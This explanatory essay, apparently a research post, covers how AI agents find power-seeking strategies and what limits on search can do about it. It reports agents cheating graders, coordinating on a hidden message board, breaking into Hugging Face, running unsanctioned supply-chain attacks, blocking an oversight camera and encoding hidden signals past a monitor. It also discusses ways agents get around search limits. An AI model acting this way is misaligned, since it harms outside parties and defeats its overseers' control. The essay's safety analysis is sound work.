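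The tests covered 17 simulated jobs that gave the agent an incentive for sabotage. *Gram* (2026) reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. Many of these cases came from what the researchers call overeagerness, in which a model plays a role too enthusiastically or pursues its goal too hard. They add in *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies* that Gemini sometimes gives too little weight to limits that its instructions only imply, and that this seems to get worse as models become more capable. The 2–3% rate can't serve as a baseline for Trajectory Labs' experiment, because the jobs were different and had their own incentives to misbehave.

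OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats in some graded tests, where METR caught it extracting hidden code that contained an expected answer. Yet in August 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist reported that it does routine software work without looking for a grader to fool (summarised in MINT Research's *Frontier Model Risks and Assurance*, 2026). A model that always tried to maximise a score would waste time on such work searching for answer keys that don't exist.

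One explanation is that the ordinary way of doing routine work usually works well, so the model has no reason to look further. Another, which nostalgebraist favours, is that the model behaves differently when a task looks like a test. If the control agents did office work while the others tried to answer benchmark questions, either explanation could account for a difference between the groups, so both groups should work on benchmark problems.

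Forty control agents might also be too few. If the true rate of misbehaviour in the control group were 2.5%, there would be a 36% chance of seeing none in 40 independent runs. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case would require about 120 runs. The runs would also have to be separate, but Trajectory Labs' agents found a way to exchange information, so one agent's discovery could change what the others did.

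## Do stronger models, and more of them, find such strategies more often?

Suppose one run finds a power-seeking strategy with probability *p*. If *n* runs are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that they all miss it. For a strategy that one run in 10,000 finds, the chance grows like this:

| Number of runs | Chance that at least one finds the strategy |
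|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

An engineer who runs the midnight agent once an evening would wait 27 years on average to see the strategy, but a company that runs it a million times a day would see the strategy about 100 times a day.

If 1,000 test runs turn up no power-seeking strategies, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. By the same formula, a model with that rate would pass such a test 5% of the time. A million runs at that rate would include about 3,000 cases.

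Copies of one model aren't fully independent, because they have the same weights and may all miss the same strategy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model can never think of the strategy, and a 50% chance that it thinks of it in 1 of every 5,000 runs. The average chance per run is still 1 in 10,000, but more runs can't raise the overall chance of finding the strategy above 50%.

The chance of finding such a strategy also varies between tasks. Suppose the midnight agent has a one-in-a-million chance of finding SSL on most evenings, but a 10% chance on one evening in 1,000, when a colleague has left the scheduler's settings open. The average is again about 1 in 10,000, and the chance that the agent finds SSL at least once in 10,000 evenings is about 64%. But a test of 100 evenings has a 90% chance of including no evening when the settings are open.

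### Forecasting from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely the riskiest queries are to produce an unwanted behaviour when a model handles far more queries than its developers tested. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. A query can have a probability of 1% even if the first answer looks fine. They then use the ten highest probabilities in the test to estimate how the maximum grows with the number of queries.

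To make this forecast, they convert each probability *p* to the score −log(−log *p*), because theory and their data suggest that the highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. For example, say the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 1% and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10%. The highest probability then becomes its own square root with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is about 32% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 56% for the riskiest of 100,000.

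Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000 queries, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also tested power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different system prompts and asking it to choose between two actions. Their forecasts of the highest probability that it would choose the bad action were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. When no system prompt in the small test used for forecasting had made the bad action the more likely choice, their error rose to 0.14 and the simpler method's rose to 0.18.

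These questions described the power-seeking action, so the model only had to choose it. Forecasting how often agents come up with such a plan themselves would take a lot of compute, because each task would need many long runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a method that estimates small probabilities by sampling a model's internal activity, and suggests using the results in forecasts like these. Jones and colleagues also assume that the mix of queries is the same in testing as in real use. A forecast based on ordinary office tasks could therefore be badly wrong if users began giving the agent impossible tasks.

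### When one agent's find reaches the others

If agents can share what they find, only one of them has to do the search. Suppose a strategy has three parts that an agent must find in order, and each attempt at a part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. An agent with one attempt at each part has a one in a billion chance of finding all three. If 1,000 of these agents work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in a million.

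If the 1,000 agents all attempt the same part and post any success for the others to use, the group has a 63% chance of finding the next part in each round and needs about five rounds to find all three. A single agent that kept its progress and never gave up would need about 3,000 attempts. The group doesn't save any work in total, but it finishes about 600 times sooner, and each member makes only about five attempts. A small search budget for each agent is therefore a poor guide to what a group can find.

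### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents began sharing what they found on a large scale, without permission. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, each in a separate environment, on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to METR, which investigated the incident with Redwood Research, the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Many agents therefore had an impossible task, as Trajectory Labs' agents did later that year.

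On 8 July, one of these agents realised it could leave messages for the others in an internal service they all used to install software, and it asked them for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face. The 1,200 agents that sent messages were about 6% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, and a smaller share if it launched more.

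A few agents made the main discoveries:

| What agents found | Who found it | What other agents did with it |
|---|---|---|
| A way to exchange messages | Agents on at least two occasions, about five hours apart | About 1,200 joined the larger board |
| A way to work out the flag for any task | A few agents, within hours | They held back, because they expected a grader to reject it |
| Working login credentials for Hugging Face, exposed on the internet | One agent, on 10 July | Others tried to reach private data |
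| A way to read files on a Hugging Face server | The same agent, early on 11 July | Another agent reproduced it, and hundreds joined the attack |
| A way to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers | One agent, that afternoon | Others moved further into the company's systems |

No single agent had to find every step. OpenAI reports that in under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access in several. METR judges that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. For example, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. But METR says that without further experiments, it can't be sure how hard these milestones were, or how much coordination helped the agents rather than distracting them.

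Sharing also spread a mistake among the agents. According to Redwood Research's summary of the investigation, they had a universal cheat within four hours. They kept searching for days because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, so the agents could have submitted the flag and passed, as an agent that had never visited the board might have done.

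In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's data for answers to the test. METR's investigation found more varied motives. An AI system read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labelled each agent with one or more reasons. It labelled 97 as interested in the grader's code or workings, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 66 more broadly in shared infrastructure or credentials. The main motive was understanding the grader for about 60% of the agents, and getting solutions or records for about 30%. METR had no time to check the labels carefully, and says these two motives were often hard to tell apart. On either account, the agents sought access that nobody had given them as a means to pass a test, so this was power-seeking in the sense used here.

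It is harder to say how much the agents had to search to come up with the idea of a message board. Most of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI describes as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained for persistence and working with other agents, among other things. OpenAI also says this training overlapped with a period when earlier agents had an unauthorised message board and internet access through the same internal service. Part of the search may therefore have happened during training, with its results retained in the learned policy. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

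Later agents could also use what earlier agents had found. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model came across files that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the service.

OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the investigators looked only at events between 7 and 13 July. They also didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own report. The investigators' report and OpenAI's differ on some details, such as whether the agent that found the credentials had two that worked or fourteen. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms for access "extremely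 restrictive".

Another weakness is that the records were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that took them some time to notice, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### What a higher rate can mean

The break-in shows what many agents can find together, but it is weaker evidence on whether a stronger model finds more. In a more direct comparison, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's newer model GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed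 such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the task's limits. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous uses, were off.

To end up in these figures, a model had to think of the attack, decide to go ahead and carry it out successfully. Very different combinations give the same two rates:

| Possible explanation (made-up figures) | Sol finds the attack | Sol then completes it | Astra finds the attack | Astra then completes it |
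|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra finds it more often | 12.6% | 50% | 58.4% | 50% |
| Both always find it, and Astra is more willing or more skilled | 100% | 6.3% | 100% | 29.2% |
| Astra finds it much more often but goes ahead less often | 7% | 90% | 73% | 40% |

The last row may have a simple explanation, since a model could become more careful in general and still do more of one particular thing, especially if it has become better at spotting the opportunity. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The security company Socket describes some of the tests from Astra's launch in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Across 54,218 tasks, 34 of Astra's actions received a serious warning, compared with 73 of Sol's, but Astra received more warnings for searching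 for credentials.

Instructions and safeguards also affect the rates. The run in which Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer was one of 122 runs of the same exercise with several models. UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

We can't calculate a rate for each model from the counts without knowing how many runs each one had. The models also had less to search for than the agents in the Hugging Face case. The programmer Simon Willison points out on his weblog that UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so they didn't have to break out of anything. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't explain how they could use the open internet. UK AISI considers this omission a possible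 cause of the agents' behavior.

An exercise in which the model is told to attack is a better measure of ability alone. In The Last Ones, one of UK AISI's simulations, breaking into a company's network takes 32 steps. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed all 32 in 2 of 10 attempts and was the second model to do so. If every step were equally hard and the model couldn't recover from a failure, that would mean a success rate of about 95% per step. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* gives a later result for Claude Mythos, 6 out of 10, but only as reported. That result would mean about 98% per step, so a small improvement at each step can triple the success rate of a long plan.

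With ten attempts, even the difference between 2 and 6 successes is uncertain, since a model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed at most twice about 5% of the time. Still, models sometimes complete 32 steps in a simulation, so it is unsafe to assume that a plan of that length is beyond them. This doesn't show whether they would come up with such a plan while working on something else.

### Testing with a hint

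Researchers could separate finding a strategy from choosing it by comparing runs with and without a hint that the option exists. In half of the midnight agent's runs, the instructions would include the sentence "This account can also edit the scheduler's settings". In the other half, they would include an equally long sentence about something useless, such as the colour of the settings page. Everything else would stay the same.

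If the hint removes the search and changes nothing else, the rate without it, divided by the rate with it, is the share of runs in which the model finds the option by itself. The results might look like this:

| Model (made-up results) | Uses the machines without the hint | Uses them with the hint | Estimated share of runs that find the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 2% | 40% | 5% |
| Newer | 20% | 40% | 50% |

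Here the newer model finds the option ten times as often but is no more willing to use it. If the hint made no difference to either model, the problem would be willingness or skill at carrying out the plan. Researchers could measure skill separately by ordering both models to take the machines in a closed simulation.

A model can also take a hint as permission, or as a trap. One way to check is to add a third group that is told the option exists but is forbidden. The test also needs well over a hundred runs without the hint, because a strategy that appears in 2% of runs could easily be missed with fewer.

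On 11 July, an agent posted a working way to read files on a Hugging Face server to the message board, which was close to giving the other agents a hint. METR followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. Only about 20% were taking part before other agents confirmed the method, but soon afterwards over 90% were. Apparently, most of them hadn't joined earlier because they lacked a way in, not because they were unwilling.

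But besides pointing out an option, the post supplied a tested method and came from a group that was already working together to cheat. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The others' example seems to have affected that agent's choice itself. Another agent suspected malicious activity and stayed out. So the jump from 20% to 90% is evidence that search had been an obstacle, but we can't tell from it how large an obstacle.

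### Reasons to expect less from stronger models

Even if a stronger model finds a strategy more often, it may not pursue it consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is a tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. Suppose two versions of the midnight agent each go wrong on ten evenings out of 100. One takes the colleagues' machines all ten times, so its errors are mostly bias, while the other does ten unrelated wrong things, so its errors are mostly variance. The paper calls variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*, and finds that failures become less coherent as models work through longer tasks. In an artificial environment built for the study, variance also came to make up most of the error as models grew larger. If real agents are like this, their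 failures will look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a hidden goal.

This inconsistency makes long power-seeking plans less likely to succeed, because an agent that keeps changing course is unlikely to finish thirty steps in the same direction. It matters much less for a plan with one decisive step. Inconsistency can also make rare discoveries more likely across many runs, just as a little randomness helped Levin tree search get past a step that its policy had almost ruled out.

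A group may also be more persistent than its members. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to an agent with much more budget left, which then organised the work of hundreds of others. The project continued even though many of the agents that contributed to it had stopped.

A second reason is that stronger models are also better at finding ordinary solutions, so they have less need to look for anything else. UK AISI's own results fit this idea. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs in which models broke the rules of cybersecurity tests, and Digital Watch gives the share of expert-level tasks that four of the same models solved:

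| Model | Expert-level tasks solved | Runs in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 7.8% |

For each company, the model that solved more tasks cheated slightly less. These gaps could be due to chance if every model had about as many runs as GPT-5.4 (475). There is no clear trend with age either, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.5, cheated in 12.6% of runs. The figures include every kind of shortcut, many of which may have gained the model no access or resources.

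A lower overall rate can also hide a higher rate among the tasks a model struggles with. Suppose an older model can't complete half of its tasks by ordinary means and looks for unauthorised access in 20% of those cases, or 10% of all runs. A newer model can't complete a quarter of the same tasks by ordinary means but looks for unauthorised access in 36% of those cases, or 9% of all runs, so it seems slightly safer. If users then give it harder tasks and it again fails at half of them, its overall rate rises to 18%.

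## Can a limit on search serve as a safeguard?

Developers can deliberately give an agent a small search budget, but they would rarely know in advance how small it must be to keep a plan like SSL out of reach. Researchers have proposed more careful limits. Quantilizers restrict how far an agent can depart from plans that people trust, a method called MONA restricts how far ahead an agent is trained to optimize, and a 2024 proposal in *Science* would restrict who may build agents that plan far ahead.

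### The best one per cent

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed *quantilizers* in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of plans that its designers trust, for example the plans that human programmers would follow, weighted by how often they would follow them. It then works as follows:

1. It ranks the plans by score.
2. It keeps the best ones, up to a total probability of *q*.
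3. It draws one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

With *q* = 1, a quantilizer imitates the trusted distribution. As *q* gets smaller, it behaves more like a planner that always picks the highest-scoring plan.

The plans it keeps have a total probability of *q*, so dividing each one's probability by *q* makes them add up to one. No plan can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was:

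new probability ≤ old probability / *q*.

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 does at most ten times as much harm on average. If *q* is 0.01 and people would follow a harmful plan once in a million times, the quantilizer follows it at most once in 10,000. The method's main attraction is that its designers don't have to know which plans are harmful.

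A simple way to approximate this quantilizer is to draw 100 plans from the trusted distribution and use the best one. The chance that they include a one-in-a-million plan is also about 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer is therefore much like a planner that can search only 1/*q* candidates, except that its designers can calculate the risk.

The bound is useful only if harmful plans make up a smaller share of the trusted distribution than *q*. Suppose 2% of the trusted plans for the midnight agent take the colleagues' machines. With *q* = 0.01, the bound is 200%, which is no limit at all because a probability can't exceed 100%. If SSL also finishes earliest, it fills the top 1%, and the quantilizer takes the machines every evening. An agent that imitated the trusted plans would take them on one evening in 50.

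The risk also adds up over many evenings, as it does for any rare strategy. Designers have to apply the method to whole plans. Applying it separately to each step of a 30-step plan would be much worse, because the plan's probability could then grow by a factor of 100 at every step.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores. In one, a one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward, so an agent that maximised its score fell over instead of hopping. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and in all three tasks they did better by the designers' real standard than agents that maximised the faulty score. Compared with agents that imitated all the demonstrations, they did clearly better only on the robot task with *q* = 0.01, and somewhat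 worse on the other two. A small *q* also leaves few examples to learn from. The pinball task had 380 recorded games, so the best 1% would be about four.

Carey also shows that the guarantee needs a limit on how much better a plan can be than its score suggests. Without that limit, a few very good plans could offset terrible ones and make the trusted distribution look safe on average, but the quantilizer might keep only the terrible ones.

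### When the trusted plans come from a model

In practice, designers would probably have to train a model to imitate trusted people. Developers already do something similar when they train language models by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from an earlier model trained only to predict text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a penalty can fail even if the people being imitated are perfectly safe.

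Their proof is about an ideal imitator that weighs every explanation of its examples and prefers those it can state as short programs. One explanation is "these people behave as they always have, until a certain new event happens, and then they maximise reward". No example contradicts this before the event. If this explanation needs a program Δ bits longer than the ordinary explanation does, the imitator still gives it at least 2^−Δ times as much weight. More examples don't reduce this ratio, though they make simple new events rarer. An agent that may depart from the imitator by about Δ bits over its lifetime can therefore wait for such an event and then maximise reward.

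A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can make a plan at most 100 times as likely as its imitator does, a departure of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A program that contains a search for the best policy would almost certainly be longer than 6.6 bits, so the theorem is mainly a concern for looser limits. But a quantilizer can inherit the imitator's uncertainty. If people would never follow a plan, but the imitator assigns it a probability of 1 in 1,000, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 might follow it up to 10% of the time.

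Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with such a penalty, and it exploited the imitator's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They call the result "not catastrophic, but it is bad". They suggest instead using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody yet knows how to build one that is practical enough to test. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought.

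### Training that looks one step ahead

MONA limits search during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. If the midnight agent opens the scheduler and SSL then finishes at ten o'clock, training makes opening the scheduler more likely, even if no person would have approved it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each step earns only

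immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this judgment without seeing how the plan turns out. An agent can still learn long plans this way, but training only encourages plans whose steps made sense to the overseer.

The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, wanted to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, which takes at least two steps that don't work without each other. They compared MONA with ordinary training in three tests:

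| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests that were correct but too easy, and poor code that passed them | Better tests, and code that did better on the researchers' own tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that hinted at nationality, and nearly perfect decisions | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality, about 70% of them right |
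| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes | Pushing in one box |

The first two tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. In the loan test, the researchers built the data so that nationality predicted every correct decision, while cash flow predicted only 70%. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the ordinary agent learned to convey it by tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern. Both methods received the same feedback and differed only in how far back training passed the rewards.

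The camera test comes closest to power-seeking, because blocking the camera disables a form of oversight. When the researchers trained the agent on rewards from further in the future, it again learned to block the camera.

These results don't show that MONA makes harmful plans harder to find. In the programming test, agents trained with MONA also tried the easy tests during training, but training didn't reinforce that behaviour. MONA mainly affects which behaviours the learned policy keeps, so it might prevent the kind of amortised search that leads an agent to propose SSL first.

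### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA almost always earns less measured reward than one trained to maximise it. This does no harm when the extra reward comes from cheating, but MONA can also keep an agent from learning good plans that look wrong to an overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later considered it brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned to play it.

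How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent learns the best possible policy if the overseer's approval is perfect. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when approval is imperfect. Heath, an independent researcher, first confirmed the main result of the camera test using the original team's released data. A neural network with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while one trained with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. He then replaced the perfect overseer with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent again never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of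 the time.

An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so this isn't much evidence of safety. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training could make the agent more useful, or bring the cheating back. The study is a partial replication and doesn't include the two language model tests.

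Cheating also returned in the original loan test when approval depended on results. The researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the copy's success as the approval for each summary. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries. An overseer who judges summaries only by their results is therefore not enough to prevent cheating.

MONA also can't prevent an agent from cheating within a single step, so the size of a step matters. In the warehouse, the agent presses the button in one step but gets the points later, when it reaches the goal, so MONA would give it no credit for pressing the button unless the overseer approved. But if one step consists of writing and running a whole program, the agent can raise a time limit and benefit from it in the same step. The overseer would then have to notice the change.

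In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that their training method isn't guaranteed to prevent harmful plans, even longer ones. Each step of such a plan might happen to look good to the overseer. The agent might also have goals that differ from its reward, and plan for them while it works. A reader objected that the training could produce actions that impress the overseer but achieve nothing. One of the authors replied that, on a task like booking a restaurant, he would expect the agent to sometimes click the wrong link and go back, but not to be useless.

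In 2025, the team considered MONA unnecessary for current systems because serious reward hacking was still rare. By September 2026, MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) had reported that modern agents often cheat, for example by writing the expected answers to tests directly into their code. This gives more reason to try MONA on real agents, but MONA wouldn't stop this trick, because it can take a single step.

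### A legal limit on planning

Quantilizers and MONA both depend on developers choosing to use them. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls for a legal limit on *long-term planning agents*, which choose plans by how well they expect each one to serve a goal over a long period. The paper argues that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger because a sufficiently capable agent could behave well whenever it recognised a test. Under the proposal, developers would not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and governments would strictly control the resources needed to build them.

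If tests can't reveal the danger, regulators would have to identify the agents by looking at how a system chooses its plans and what resources went into building it. Cohen and colleagues therefore also propose mandatory reporting.

An agent's computing resources are an imperfect sign of what it can do. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents by how long a sequence of actions they carry out on their own. It objects that limits on computing scale miss abilities that come from computation while an agent is running. In the Hex experiments, programs with less training could make up for it by searching more during play. A developer might therefore stay below a limit on training and compensate with more search when the agent runs, though nobody knows how well this would work for planning in the real world.

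Long-term planning is also difficult to define. A learned policy can produce a good first move in a long sequence without searching through the rest, as the chess model without search did. Several short-lived agents can also carry out a long plan together by passing notes to each other, as OpenAI's agents did in the break-in at Hugging Face, and a law that covered only planning by single agents would not apply to this.

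The proposed ban is better suited to preventing a lasting takeover, which probably requires long-term planning, than to preventing small acts such as SSL. Unlike a search budget, it also doesn't depend on a capable agent failing to notice something. But it would rule out useful agents too, including ones that could manage a long research project.

### The same search finds good ideas

Any limit on search can keep a planner from using good plans as well as harmful ones. The quantilizer's bound applies to all plans, so if an excellent new way to speed up the weather simulation has a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will also use it, on average, at most once in 10,000 evenings. Lowering *q* loosens the bound for both this plan and the harmful one.

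The loss is small for routine work, where the trusted distribution already contains good plans. It is largest for research and other work in which people want an agent to think of something they haven't. If an agent would prefer the harmful plan, a limit on search also relies on the agent missing that plan, which Carlsmith regards as a mistake by the agent's own standards. Better planning tends to remove such mistakes.

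### A plan for a larger budget

Instrumental convergence applies to a search budget as it does to other resources, because more time to think helps with almost any task. A plan to raise the budget can be short, as when the AI Scientist edited its own time limit.

Suppose the row-by-row planner has a budget of ten, so it can't reach SSL, which is fifteenth on its list. If the fourth plan on the list raises the budget to 100, the planner can find that plan, carry it out and then reach SSL. As long as the planner is willing to raise its budget, the limit works only if it also keeps the planner from finding any way around it.

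An agent could also get around the limit without editing it, by starting a second agent, leaving notes for its next run, or handing its work to an agent with more budget left, as happened on the message board at OpenAI. Critics of satisficing raised a similar objection long ago, that an agent that only needs a good enough result might build another agent that maximises. MIRI answered in 2015 that a quantilizer won't do this if delegating to a maximiser would be bizarre under its trusted distribution. Programmers now routinely hand work to AI agents, so such delegation might no longer be bizarre under a distribution learned from their work.

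Developers can make it harder for an agent to get around a limit on its search. They can enforce the limit on a separate machine that the agent can't change, delete its notes after each run, and count the compute of any agents it starts against its budget. They can also let it ask a person for more time, which the person can refuse. A stopping rule that penalizes search gives the agent less reason to seek a larger budget. Under MONA, training gives the agent no credit for raising its budget if the increase only helps in later steps, unless the overseer approves.

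### Making harmful plans the harder ones to find

Limiting search may be enough of a safeguard if harmful plans take more search to find than ordinary ones, because the planner will then usually find an ordinary plan first and stop. Defenders of limited search therefore don't need to claim that a planner can never find a harmful plan.

Suppose an agent draws plans at random until one works or its budget runs out. One draw in 10 gives an ordinary plan that works, and one in 1,000 gives a power-seeking plan that works. The last column is for a task where no ordinary plan can work.

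| Search budget | Uses an ordinary plan | Uses a power-seeking plan | Uses a power-seeking plan when no ordinary plan works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87% | 0.9% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 63% |

Cutting the search budget from 1,000 to 100 makes power-seeking much rarer on impossible tasks, and the agent still completes almost all the ordinary tasks it could before. A budget of 20 reduces the risk further, but the agent fails at about one ordinary task in eight. On ordinary tasks, the agent avoids power-seeking mostly because ordinary strategies take less search to find, and the budget matters mainly when those strategies are unavailable.

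Developers can widen the difference in how hard ordinary and power-seeking plans are to find. Good tools and clear documentation make ordinary plans easier to find, and separate accounts and narrow permissions remove some power-seeking plans. Accepting "I couldn't do this" as an answer gives the agent an ordinary way to end an impossible task.

Training can also narrow the difference. If rewards for finishing early raise the frequency of power-seeking plans from one draw in 1,000 to one in 20, the agent uses such a plan on about a third of ordinary tasks, whether its budget is 20 draws or 1,000. Even the original 1% adds up over many runs, so a company that uses the agent at scale would need a much larger difference than in this example, or an agent that rejects most of the power-seeking plans it finds.
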